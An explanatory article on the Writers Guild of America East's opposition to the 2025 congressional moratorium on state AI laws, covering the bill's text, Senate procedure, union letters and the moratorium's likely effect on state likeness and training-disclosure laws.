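# The Writers Guild of America's opposition to the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

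## The proposed ban on state AI laws and the two writers' unions

In the spring of 2025, the United States Congress considered a proposal to stop states from enforcing most of their laws on artificial intelligence (AI) for ten years. The proposal, known as the AI moratorium, was one section of H.R. 1, the tax and spending bill that its sponsors named the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The House of Representatives passed the bill with the moratorium on 22 May. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by a vote of 99 to 1, and the rest of the bill became law three days later.

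Labor unions, including the Writers Guild of America East (WGAE), were among those who asked Congress to drop the moratorium. WGAE's members write for film, television, news and online media. WGAE and its sister union, the Writers Guild of America West (WGAW), share a studio contract and a brand, but they are separate organizations, and each signs political statements in its own name.

### The House text

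Congress had passed little AI legislation by then. Fortune (2025) noted one exception, a bill awaiting President Trump's signature to increase penalties for spreading intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The states had been far more active. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* reported about 1,000 AI bills enacted or pending in states and localities.

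The moratorium was in section 43201(c) of H.R. 1, after a much smaller provision for buying AI tools to modernize the Department of Commerce's computers. Under the amended text, printed in the *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*, "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" certain laws for ten years from enactment. A political subdivision is a county, city or other local body, so the ban would have applied to New York City's ordinances as well as New York State's statutes.

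The version of the ban that the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved in mid-May covered any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (software that scores, sorts or recommends where a person would otherwise decide). Much of the commentary quotes that wording, but the House changed it before the vote. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, the version that passed, by 215 votes to 214, covered laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" such systems where they had "entered into interstate commerce". The interstate commerce condition probably narrowed the ban very little, since almost any commercial software crosses state lines. The definitions were also broad, taking in facial recognition and generative AI according to the Washington Examiner, which noted that the ban would apply to new AI laws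 on hiring, housing and government benefits.

The ban would still have let states enforce laws that remove legal obstacles to AI, as Gross reported in *U.S. House Republicans aim to ban state-level AI laws for 10 years*, and, roughly, general laws that treat AI the same as other technology doing the same job. The House added an exception for laws that carry criminal penalties.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* states that legislatures could still have passed AI laws under the moratorium, but were unlikely to adopt laws they could not enforce. Existing laws would have remained on the books but gone unenforced until 2035. Some press accounts described the moratorium, not quite accurately, as a ban on passing AI laws.

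The legal term for this is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. In its familiar form, Congress writes a rule and conflicting state rules give way, but Section 43201(c) contained no federal rule for AI developers to follow. In a law-journal article on the provision, Hung (2026) treats as the open question how to understand a statute that goes beyond displacing conflicting regulation and threatens "the space for any local voice" for ten years.

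### The Byrd rule and the broadband money

Most contested bills need sixty votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. Under budget reconciliation, a bill that changes mandatory spending, revenue or the debt limit can pass by a simple majority, as the American Hospital Association's *Budget Reconciliation 101* (2025) explains. H.R. 1 used this procedure and passed the Senate after Vice President JD Vance broke a 50–50 tie, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025).

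In exchange, the Senate restricts what such a bill may contain. In 1985, Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia complained that a single reconciliation bill contained 122 items that did not belong in it, and the Senate soon adopted the rule named after him. Under the Byrd rule, any senator may object to "extraneous" matter. If the presiding officer, on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, upholds the objection, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Sixty senators can waive the rule. It does not apply in the House, so the House could pass the moratorium as a flat ban.

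The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025), by the analyst Tori Gorman, describes six tests for extraneous matter, two of which bear on the moratorium. A provision must change federal spending or revenue, or the "terms and conditions" on which the government spends or collects money. Its effect on the budget must also not be "merely incidental" to its effect on policy. Because this second test compares the two effects, a provision can fail it even when the sum involved is very large.

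Gorman's best example is from 2015, when Republicans tried to use reconciliation to repeal the requirement that most Americans have health insurance. The parliamentarian advised against it because the change in policy far outweighed the savings, even though repealing the requirement along with a similar mandate on employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years. Senators then kept the requirement but cut the tax penalty for ignoring it to zero, which the parliamentarian accepted. Some people argued that the two versions had the same effect, but the second worked by changing what people owed in tax.

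The moratorium was changed in a similar way. A flat ban on enforcing state AI laws moves little or no federal money, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the measure, judged that such a ban was unlikely to survive the Byrd rule. On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, released a new text that tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for extending internet service. According to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025), the text offered $500 million in new BEAD money for AI infrastructure, but only to states that paused their AI rules.

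This fits the Byrd rule much better. Gorman notes that eligibility criteria for a federal benefit usually count as terms and conditions of spending. The new $500 million presumably mattered too, because an eligibility condition has to apply to some spending, and the government had already committed the original BEAD money to the states. (The Center for American Progress dates the $500 million to a later draft of 25 June, but Roll Call and Axios' *Senate Commerce reconciliation ties AI ban to broadband funds* (2025) both place it in the 5 June text.) *States that regulate AI will be cut out of $42B broadband fund* suggested at the time that Cruz might be looking for a way around the rule.

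Cruz and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, disagreed about how much money a state stood to lose. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) found a clause in the June text that let the Commerce Department "deobligate", or take back, grants from a state that broke the moratorium. This put existing funding at risk as well as the new money. Cruz revised the text on 25 June, now calling the moratorium "voluntary" and a "temporary pause", and his office's release, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, referred to an "optional $500 million". In the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), Cantwell maintained that his new language still held $42 billion "hostage". Spread evenly over fifty states, the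 smaller sum is about $10 million each and the larger about $850 million each. A state with strong views on AI could turn down $10 million, but probably not many would give up $850 million.

The parliamentarian cleared the revised text, according to the Center for American Progress. Cruz then negotiated another rewrite with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, cutting the moratorium from ten years to five. Their agreement collapsed within days, and Cruz voted with 98 colleagues to strike his own provision.

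### The case for the moratorium

Supporters of the ban mainly objected to the patchwork of state laws. A company that sells one AI system across the country may face different requirements in every state, so it must either adapt the product to each state or build it to the strictest standard everywhere. Both options cost money, and the burden is heaviest for a small developer with no legal department. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution gives the federal government authority over interstate commerce. But even he was unsure that the House's ban could get through Senate procedure.

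Cruz objected more to the content of state rules than to their variety. In his summary of the June text, he promised to keep states that took BEAD money from "strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation", a reference to the European Union's more prescriptive approach. White House advisers and large technology companies also backed the moratorium, and supporters argued that Chinese developers would gain if state rules slowed American ones.

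The patchwork argument has some merit, even for people who favor regulation. The figure of 1,000 bills overstates the problem because it combines enacted bills with pending ones, many of which never pass. The larger weakness is that Moreno's point supports a national AI law, and the moratorium was not one. It would have given developers uniformity by suspending state rules for ten years, without requiring Congress to write a federal rule in that time. That is reasonable to someone who thinks most state AI laws do more harm than good, but its value to someone who wants a single good rule in place of fifty uneven ones depends on whether Congress would have acted later, with less pressure to do so. The argument about China is similarly incomplete, because it assumes that state laws slow developers by an amount that matters, and a law on disclosure in hiring imposes a very different burden from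 a law on training frontier models.

Opinion did not divide neatly by party either. In *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*, published on the website of the conservative outlet Fox News, Cochrane (2025) attacked the moratorium for sidelining the states just as AI was beginning to change American life.

### Two guilds and one studio contract

WGAE dates from 1954 and has more than 7,500 members. Writers Guild of America East's *What is the Guild?* groups them by the kind of contract they work under: writers for film, television and streaming; writers of broadcast, cable and streaming news; and writers and editors of online publications. WGAW is larger, with around 14,000 members, and traces its history to 1933. It represents writers of series, feature films, news programs and other content, mostly in Hollywood. By custom, writers join the guild for the side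 of the Mississippi River where they start out.

The two guilds differ in their ties to the rest of organized labor. WGAE belongs to the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. Its members voted to join in 1989, which also brought the guild into the federation's Department for Professional Employees (DPE), a coalition of unions for professional workers. The Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild, East, Joins AFL-CIO* noted that the decision did not involve the West guild, and WGAW still belongs to no national federation. A letter from the AFL-CIO or the DPE therefore comes from a body that includes WGAE but not WGAW.

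The two guilds do, however, bargain together. They negotiate the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA) with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which represents the studios and streaming companies. In that contract, "WGA" means both guilds collectively, but it doesn't necessarily mean both in a political letter.

AI was one of the issues in the nearly five-month strike that preceded the 2023 contract. Writers Guild of America West's *Artificial Intelligence* and Writers Guild of America East's *Artificial Intelligence* list the resulting terms in the same words. Under those terms, AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces can be "literary material", the category on which a screenwriter's pay and credit depend. A studio therefore cannot hand someone an unpublished AI-generated screenplay and pay only a rewrite fee, because the person who reworks it counts as the first writer.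 A company must tell writers when material it gives them comes from AI. It cannot require them to use AI, though they may choose to if the company agrees.

The two sides settled much less about the use of scripts to train AI systems. The guilds reserved the right to argue that the contract "or other law" already prohibits it, and the companies agreed to meet and discuss their use of AI.

The 2026 contract, which runs to 1 May 2030, keeps these terms and adds one on training. OnLabor (2026) reported that over 90% of voting members approved it. Under the Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026), a company must notify the guild in writing if it licenses covered scripts for training, but only if the licensee is an unaffiliated third party, the company receives payment, and the system is a commercial one open to the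 public that will use the scripts to create new outputs. A studio would owe no notice under this clause for training a private model for its own use or for licensing scripts to a sister company. After notice, the guild may ask for a meeting about the license, "including remuneration, if any", but it cannot veto the deal, and the clause does not guarantee writers a share of the money. WGAW's web page on AI slightly overstates the clause, since it can be read to mean that the notice itself must cover payment to writers. Writers Guild of America West's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* is closer to the contract.

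Because a collective bargaining agreement is a contract, all of these terms bind only the companies that sign it, and better drafting could not have changed that. Writers Guild of America West's *Guide to the Guild* explains that a company must become a signatory before it hires a writer or buys a script under the agreement. An AI developer that copies scripts from the internet does neither, so it has no duty under the MBA to disclose anything, and a studio that never granted it a license has nothing to report. Many of WGAE's own members are also outside the MBA. Its news and online-media members depend on contracts negotiated workplace by workplace, and WGAE reports AI protections in "multiple" online-media contracts, not all of them.

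The guilds need legislation to reach companies that have signed no agreement with them, and both have sought it. WGAE says it is pursuing federal and state AI bills with other unions. WGAW wrote in support of California's Assembly Bill 412, which would require AI developers to give copyright owners information about how their works were used in training. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill in February 2025, three months before the House voted to stop states from enforcing laws that regulate AI models. WGAW's support for the bill does not by itself establish its position on that federal moratorium.

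## What each guild signed and said

WGAE publicly opposed the moratorium at least twice in June 2025. It signed a joint letter to senators on 18 June, and around the end of the month it urged people to phone their senators and ask them to remove the provision. WGAW is not known to have signed a letter, alerted its members or issued a joint statement with WGAE about the moratorium.

A statement in a guild's own name is the best evidence of what the guild thinks. A guild that signs a joint letter commits itself to the letter's request, though someone else may have chosen the reasons and wording. A federation's letter is weaker evidence about any one member union, because the federation's officers can send it without collecting signatures. The evidence of WGAE's opposition includes all three kinds of document. WGAW belongs to neither the AFL-CIO nor the DPE, so letters from those bodies aren't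 evidence of its position.

### What both guilds had already asked for

The two guilds had taken a shared position on federal AI law a year earlier. On 27 March 2024, they wrote to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, together with the journalists' union NewsGuild-CWA and the broadcast workers' union NABET-CWA. According to Writers Guild of America East's *Unions Call on Congress to Ensure Journalists, Film and TV Writers* (2024), the unions wanted any AI law to prevent companies from replacing journalists and creative professionals with AI, or from replicating their work without consent or fair pay, "whether or not they own the copyrights". That condition is important for screenwriters because the studio usually owns the copyright in a script. The unions also asked for safeguards against AI surveillance of workers, protection for voice, likeness and "written talent", and a legal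 right to bargain over AI at work.

None of these requests, as WGAE summarized them, concerned state law. A federal AI law can set a minimum that states may exceed, or it can replace state rules entirely, and the summary does not show which the unions would have accepted. Both guilds clearly wanted federal protections, and the moratorium contained none. But the 2024 letter came more than a year before the House voted on the moratorium, so it cannot be treated as WGAW's position on the moratorium.

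Both guilds also signed a letter about the 2025 budget bill itself. On 11 May, Sam Wheeler, WGAE's executive director, and Ellen Stutzman, who holds the same post at WGAW, joined a coalition letter to President Trump, which IATSE (2025) published. (IATSE is the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees, the union of film and stage crews.) The other signatories included the studios' trade association and the actors Jon Voight and Sylvester Stallone, in their role as Trump's ambassadors to Hollywood. The coalition wanted three tax measures in the bill:

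- a 15% corporate tax rate for domestic manufacturing, with film and television production counted as manufacturing;
- an extension of the rule that lets producers deduct costs in the year they incur them, with the usual cap raised from $15 million to $30 million;
- a right to set losses against profits from earlier years.

The letter doesn't mention AI, but that is weak evidence of anything, since the letter was about tax and the House committee did not approve the moratorium until three days later. A union hoping for tax breaks may have been reluctant to attack other parts of the same bill, but other Hollywood unions (IATSE, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and WGAE) signed the letter and then opposed the moratorium.

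### The AFL-CIO letter of 18 June

In the joint letter to senators, which the AFL-CIO (2025) published, the unions called the moratorium "particularly reckless" and "one of many reasons to oppose the current legislation", and asked the Senate to strip it from any final bill. WGAE signed this letter against the whole bill five weeks after asking Trump to support tax measures in it. The two letters are compatible, because a union can want one provision and still oppose the bill as a whole, but the joint letter went well beyond AI.

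The unions mainly argued that the states had acted on AI and Congress had not. All fifty states had introduced AI legislation or regulations, they wrote, and around forty had passed some, often with support from both parties. They listed seven areas where they saw AI doing harm, with examples such as secret algorithms that set nurses' schedules, monitoring of warehouse workers in bathrooms, and discriminatory hiring software.

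Creative workers are one of the seven groups. According to the letter, journalists, film and television crews, writers and performers "see their work, including their likeness, being stolen by generative AI", and the technology directly threatens their livelihoods. The quotation combines two complaints: writers usually object to developers copying their scripts or articles to train models, while actors are more likely to worry about imitations of their voice or face. The unions did not name a state law against either practice, so the passage explains why creative workers fear AI but not what protection the moratorium would have taken from them.

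WGAE probably did not write this passage for the June letter. The same wording had already appeared in AFL-CIO's *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI*, which Jody Calemine, the federation's director of government affairs, sent to House members on behalf of its 63 affiliated unions. WGAE or another entertainment union may have suggested the passage for that letter. Calemine alone signed it, so it represents WGAE only as an AFL-CIO affiliate, whereas the guild endorsed the wording directly in June.

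In the House letter, Calemine also made an argument that the unions left out of their June letter. The House had exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties, and Calemine objected that a state would then have to criminalize any AI problem it wanted to address. People would depend on prosecutors and have no rights of their own to enforce, which is a serious drawback for a writer who wants payment from a company. In June, the unions complained only in general terms that the exceptions were too narrow to save any real safeguard.

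The letter to senators ends with the claim that, because Congress had failed to pass meaningful AI regulation, "states remain our last line of defense". This is a strong reply to the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. It would lose most of its force against a federal law that overrode state laws but protected workers well, which is close to what the guilds had asked Schumer for in 2024. "Last line" is also somewhat overstated, because general laws and union contracts would still have provided limited protection.

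The unions also argued that nobody could predict what harm AI would do in the next year, let alone over ten. Although the same uncertainty could be a reason for states to wait, a bad state AI law would be easier to fix than a mistaken moratorium. A state legislature can amend its law at its next session, while lifting the moratorium early would have taken another act of Congress.

In the letter, the unions were less careful in describing the provision they opposed. They said it "would bar states from enforcing" AI regulations, much as Calemine had described the House version. But by 18 June the Senate text let a state keep its laws if it gave up federal broadband money, which the unions did not mention. The omission matters less if Cantwell was right that states risked losing existing grants as well as new money.

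The published letter has 33 names, the AFL-CIO and 32 others. Besides WGAE, they include the DPE, SAG-AFTRA, IATSE, the stage actors' union Actors' Equity, the American Federation of Musicians, and unions of teachers, nurses, autoworkers, mineworkers and professional football players. Counts in the press differ because unions kept joining. IATSE announced that it had joined the AFL-CIO and 18 national labor organizations. The AFL-CIO's transportation department (TTD) and its New York City council (NYC CLC) each published a piece titled *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws*. TTD's gave 29, with WGAE already among them, and NYC CLC's gave the final 32.

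WGAW is not on the list. The AFL-CIO organized the letter and may never have offered it to a union outside the federation, so WGAW's absence is not a sign that it disagreed.

### WGAE's appeal to phone senators

WGAE also issued its own appeal. The guild warned that a Senate vote could come that afternoon, gave the Senate's telephone number and told readers to "demand they strip the AI moratorium from the budget bill". The appeal appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a collection of criticism compiled by Cantwell's side of the committee. The amendment was a late compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and added exceptions. The committee gave no date for the appeal, but the guild probably issued it around 30 June, because it expected a vote that afternoon.

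This is better evidence of WGAE's position than its place among 33 signatories, because it shows the guild itself trying to mobilize people. But WGAE gave few reasons there. It described the provision as one that "stops states and localities from regulating artificial intelligence" and did not mention writers, scripts or likenesses. It also did not mention the compromise, though the committee presented the quotation as a reaction to it. Still, a demand to strip the moratorium implies that a five-year version was unacceptable.

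The AFL-CIO made the detailed labor case against the compromise. In a letter of 30 June, Calemine (2025) urged senators to support an amendment by Cantwell and Senator Ed Markey that would delete the moratorium. Calemine argued that the compromise was in one respect "dangerously worse than the original version". Under it, people could not use even long-standing common law, the law built up through judges' decisions, against AI abuses if doing so placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on technology companies. That could affect claims for fraud, invasion of privacy or negligence. WGAE wanted the same result, but no individual union signed the letter, and the common-law argument is the federation's.

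Some other unions explained their positions at more length. NewsGuild-CWA (2025), which had joined both writers' guilds in the letter to Schumer, sent senators its own letter on 26 June on behalf of journalists and media workers. It stressed that it did not oppose the use of AI and had won more than three dozen contracts that cover the technology. In announcing the 18 June letter, IATSE added its own argument that the moratorium would leave AI policy to a "historically gridlocked Congress". The Dramatists Guild, an organization for playwrights and other stage writers that is separate from both WGAE and WGAW, gave its members a script for calling Congress.

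### Letters that neither guild signed

The Human Artistry Campaign, an international coalition formed around the use of AI in the arts, made the creative industries' fullest case against the moratorium. On 23 May, the day after the House vote, 33 of its member organizations sent the letter *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) to Schumer and John Thune, the Senate's Democratic and Republican leaders. Most of the signatories work in music or performance.

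They made three points, all more specific than anything in the AFL-CIO's passage on creative workers. First, they said the moratorium would put at risk state laws against invasive deepfakes, which are realistic AI imitations of real people. Second, it would put at risk state laws requiring developers to disclose their training material, and without disclosure an artist might find it "difficult or impossible" to prove that a company had copied their work. Third, the organizations noted that Congress typically enacts a baseline of federal protection before it overrides state rules, and that this bill had none. They accepted that a uniform federal standard could be useful, but objected to removing state protections with nothing to replace them.

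The disclosure argument is especially relevant to WGAW, which had endorsed a California disclosure bill, AB 412, in March, but neither writers' guild signed the letter. SAG-AFTRA, IATSE and the DPE did, and WGAE is indirectly connected to the letter as a member of the DPE coalition. The organizations wrote "as members of the Human Artistry Campaign", so a union outside the campaign would have had no clear basis for signing.

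The guilds also did not sign either of the two broader letters led by the advocacy group Demand Progress. The 19 May letter to the House (National Consumer Law Center, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, 2025) has about 140 signatories, mainly civil rights, consumer and labor groups. They warned that a company could deliberately design an algorithm that caused foreseeable harm and remain "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". Largely the same group wrote to the Senate on 25 June, calling the link to broadband funding "budgetary blackmail" and rejecting every version of the moratorium (Demand Progress, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, 2025).

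Actors' Equity, the American Federation of Musicians and the Costume Designers Guild signed both letters, so entertainment unions could take part. But SAG-AFTRA and IATSE signed neither, though both opposed the moratorium elsewhere. A union's absence from one of these lists is therefore very weak evidence of its views.

### The West guild's filings

The Writers Guild of America West publicly lists its policy filings, letters and position papers in *Public Policy Documents*. The list has no entry on the moratorium, and none of any kind between 23 May and 4 August 2025. On 23 May, the day after the House vote, the guild filed letters supporting two California bills, one on antitrust penalties and the other on health care costs.

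The gap is some evidence that WGAW did not join a formal letter to Congress against the moratorium, because the list would probably include one. It covers letters that WGAW signed with other groups as well as its own, and both the Schumer letter and the tax letter to Trump are on it. Its entries run to December 2025, so the guild had about five months to add anything it signed in June.

The list does not include every position the guild has taken. An undated article in WGAW's magazine, Written By, reports that the guild endorsed federal legislation requiring AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works in their training data, but the list has no entry for that endorsement. The list also covers formal documents, so it would not normally include an email to members or a social media post. A list like this would miss a message such as WGAE's appeal to phone senators.

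WGAW had reasons to oppose the moratorium, above all its support for AB 412, but neither those reasons nor its later positions show that it decided to oppose the moratorium publicly. In spring 2026 WGAW, without WGAE, signed the letter in Economic Policy Institute's *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation*, which asked Congress to leave states room to make their own AI rules, but the 2025 moratorium had failed most of a year earlier.

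## Whether the moratorium would have blocked the laws that protect creative workers

The creative organizations' argument against the moratorium depends on four claims:

1. State laws protect creative workers from AI.
2. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing those laws.
3. No federal law would have taken their place.
4. Losing them would have been worse than living with rules that differ from state to state.

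The argument that the moratorium would have blocked laws protecting creative workers is fairly strong for actors and singers. It is weaker for screenwriters, because the state laws that opponents of the moratorium usually cited protect voices and faces, while screenwriters mainly object to AI developers training on their scripts.

### Voices, faces and scripts

The usual example was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which Governor Bill Lee signed in 2024. According to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025), it created liability for using AI to copy a person's voice or likeness without permission. Tennessee already had a law against the unauthorized commercial use of someone's name or picture, and the ELVIS Act extended it to voices. The act also allows suits against anyone who distributes software whose main purpose is to make unauthorized copies, so a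 singer can sue the maker of such a tool as well as whoever released the fake song.

California passed two narrower laws the same year, both with the support of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. AB 2602 covers contract terms that let a producer use a digital replica, a computer-made imitation of a performer, in place of the performer's own work. It voids such a term only if the contract fails to describe the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union, although SAG-AFTRA's summary suggests that both safeguards are required. AB 1836 bars producers from digitally recreating a dead person's voice or likeness without the consent of their estate.

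These laws mainly serve performers. Some writers appear on camera or host podcasts and could use them too, but a developer can train a model on every script a screenwriter has sold without imitating anyone's voice or face.

WGAW described the writers' problem in a statement to California legislators on 10 December 2025, five months after the Senate struck the moratorium. Film and television writers, Writers Guild of America West (2025) explained, "generally are not copyright holders of the works they create". The studio usually owns the script, and the writer has contractual rights instead, including payment when a company reuses the work. The guild called training on copyrighted material without consent theft, and said that it cuts writers off from this income. As evidence it cited an investigation by The Atlantic, which it said had found more than 139,000 film and television scripts in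 AI training data. (The collection in question, OpenSubtitles, consists of subtitles, so it contains the dialogue but not the rest of the screenplay.)

A writer who does not own the copyright usually cannot sue for infringement, and the writer and the studio may both be unaware that a developer has used the script. California partly addressed the second problem with AB 2013, enacted in 2024, which required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data by January 2026. Writers can learn very little about any one script from such a summary.

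AB 412, which WGAW supported, would have gone further. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes the June 2026 version. A copyright owner could ask a developer whether it had trained on particular works. The developer would have 30 days to search its records and list any of those works it found. If it failed to answer, the owner could sue for the greater of $1,000 per violation or actual damages, and each further day of delay would count as another violation. The bill's author had also agreed to give developers 30 days to fix a violation before an owner could sue.

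Only the owner of a work listed with the US Copyright Office could have made a request, so a studio could have asked about one of its films but the film's writer could not. A writer would normally still own an unsold script and could have asked about it if it was registered with the Copyright Office, not just with WGAW's script registry. WGAW presumably supported the bill because a studio that learns of unlicensed training may sue or demand a license, and writers can then bargain for a share of the money, though the bill itself would not have given them one. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told a 2026 hearing that it "does not say whether or how models can be trained", according to a CalMatters transcript.

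AB 412 never became law. The Assembly passed it by 45 votes to 16 on 12 May 2025, ten days before the House of Representatives approved the moratorium, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. Its first committee vote in the state Senate came almost thirteen months later, on 8 June 2026. The California Senate Appropriations Committee held it "under submission" on 13 August 2026, according to the committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026). In practice, this ended the bill's chances in the 2025–26 session, and supporters would need to introduce a new one.

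The moratorium therefore threatened one modest disclosure law that California had already passed and the chance of a better one, AB 412. That chance had some value to writers, though California's legislature itself stopped the bill.

### The ELVIS Act under three versions of the moratorium

The ELVIS Act's survival would have depended largely on how closely a court thought it was tied to AI. Its basic rule against using a person's voice without permission applies to human impersonators as well as software. Its provision on tools for copying voices is aimed much more directly at AI companies.

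The House text exempted general laws that treat AI like other technology doing the same job. Tennessee could have argued that this exception covered the basic rule, but it would have had more trouble defending the provision on tools. The House text also exempted laws with criminal penalties, but that exemption would not have helped a singer who wanted damages.

Creative groups assumed that the moratorium would block the act. In May 2025, IATSE's *Three US Policy Developments Regarding Artificial Intelligence for Behind-the-Scenes Entertainment Workers* gave the act as an example of the state protections at stake. The Dramatists Guild passed on an alert from the Society of Composers & Lyricists warning that the House provision would override the act. Neither organization explained why the exception for general laws would not apply.

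The Senate committee text was less restrictive for Tennessee because it tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. The state could have kept enforcing the Elvis Act by turning the money down. The text also still exempted "generally applicable" laws. On 26 June Cruz told Privacy Daily that his text "does not impact in any way the Elvis Act in Tennessee". Blackburn, who represents Tennessee, was not convinced, and Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina said he was trying to help the two find a resolution.

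Blackburn and Cruz announced an amendment on 29 June. It would cut the moratorium to five years and, Blackburn told Axios (2025), "exempt state laws that protect kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* reproduces the exception, which covered any "generally applicable law or regulation". Its examples included "rights of publicity, protection of a person's name, image, voice, or likeness". The list ended with "a body of common law", followed by the condition that the exempted law be one that "may address without undue or disproportionate burden artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems, in order to "reasonably effectuate" its broader purpose.

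In *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, concluded that the exemption would probably fail to protect the ELVIS Act. They reasoned that such laws are aimed almost exclusively at AI, so AI companies bear nearly all of the burden, which makes it disproportionate. They read the condition about disproportionate burdens as applying to every item on the exemption's list, partly because a comma separated it from the words "common law". The version that Cantwell's office printed lacks that comma, so the condition could more easily apply to common law alone. Their better argument was that the condition makes more sense for a statute written with AI in mind than for common law, which is general by nature. Two advocacy groups, EPIC (2025) and Public Citizen, raised the same concern about the burden clause.

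R Street, a free-market think tank that supported the moratorium, defended the new wording in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. It argued that generally applicable laws had been exempt all along and that the compromise merely named a few of them. It expected states to abuse the exception by passing AI rules under more general titles.

R Street's reading has some merit. A court would hesitate to hold that Congress had named likeness laws in an exception that no modern likeness law could meet. A judge might also decide that a ban on unauthorized voice copying burdens voice-copying software no more than its purpose requires, which is not obviously "undue". I think these arguments would have been enough to save the basic rule of Tennessee's act in many courts, but performers would have had to litigate first, and a musician whose voice is on a fake recording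 needs a quick remedy. If Cruz was right that his earlier text did not affect the act, the compromise made things worse for Tennessee by adding a test that the act had not previously faced.

The AFL-CIO's main objection, in Calemine's letter of 30 June, was that the burden condition also applied to common-law claims. This matters to performers because courts protected voices long before states wrote laws about AI. In 1988, a federal appeals court allowed Bette Midler to sue over a car advertisement that used a singer who sounded like her.

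The sponsors defended the compromise more broadly, with Blackburn emphasizing its exemptions and Cruz telling CFO Dive that the pause could be a victory for "American entrepreneurs, Little Tech, small businesses". R Street responded more directly that common-law remedies were already outside the moratorium. That does not really answer Calemine, because if the earlier text exempted common law without conditions, adding a condition narrowed the exemption. Still, Calemine probably overstated the practical effect, because ordinary rules on fraud and negligence apply to everyone, and Arnold and Bullock thought they were unlikely to burden AI disproportionately.

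California's AB 2602 and AB 1836 would have been more likely than the ELVIS Act to be blocked under the House text, because both California laws specifically address digital replicas. Under the compromise, they would have had the same protection as other likeness laws, subject to the same condition.

Blackburn had won a concession for creators' voices and faces, but not for the use of their work in training. AB 2013, the training disclosure law, applies only to AI developers, so it is hard to describe as a general law, and the compromise did not list disclosure among its examples. Cantwell's office named it first among the laws directly regulating AI that the moratorium would have blocked.

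In principle, California could have refused the money and kept all of its laws. Cantwell disputed how free that choice was, arguing that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could withhold a state's other broadband funding until it accepted the new money along with the moratorium.

### What federal law offered instead

The main federal proposal on likenesses is the NO FAKES Act, which Blackburn sponsors with Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat. Donaldson (2026) explains in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* that the bill would give every individual a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. People and companies that make or distribute unauthorized replicas would be liable. This would in effect extend Tennessee's protection nationwide, and a singer could rely on it wherever the fake was made.

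Congress has considered the idea for three years without enacting it. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* lists a discussion draft in 2023 and bills in 2024, 2025 and May 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the latest version on 18 June 2026. RIAA, the record labels' trade association, claimed in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) that the White House's legislative framework for AI also supports it. But Cruz single-handedly blocked the bill on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). It will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

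The opponents' prediction has therefore held up well for performers. If the moratorium had passed in July 2025, some of performers' state protections would have been in doubt for at least the seventeen months since, with no federal right to replace them. The senator who wrote the Senate's moratorium also blocked the most advanced attempt to create such a right.

Scripts are different because copyright is already federal law. The moratorium would have restricted only the states, so a studio could still have sued an AI developer for infringement. The Copyright Act already bars states from creating rights equivalent to copyright, which probably rules out a California law requiring developers to pay to train on scripts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought that AB 412 avoided this bar because it neither prohibited training nor required payment for it. The committee was less certain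 whether a court might find a broader conflict with federal copyright law.

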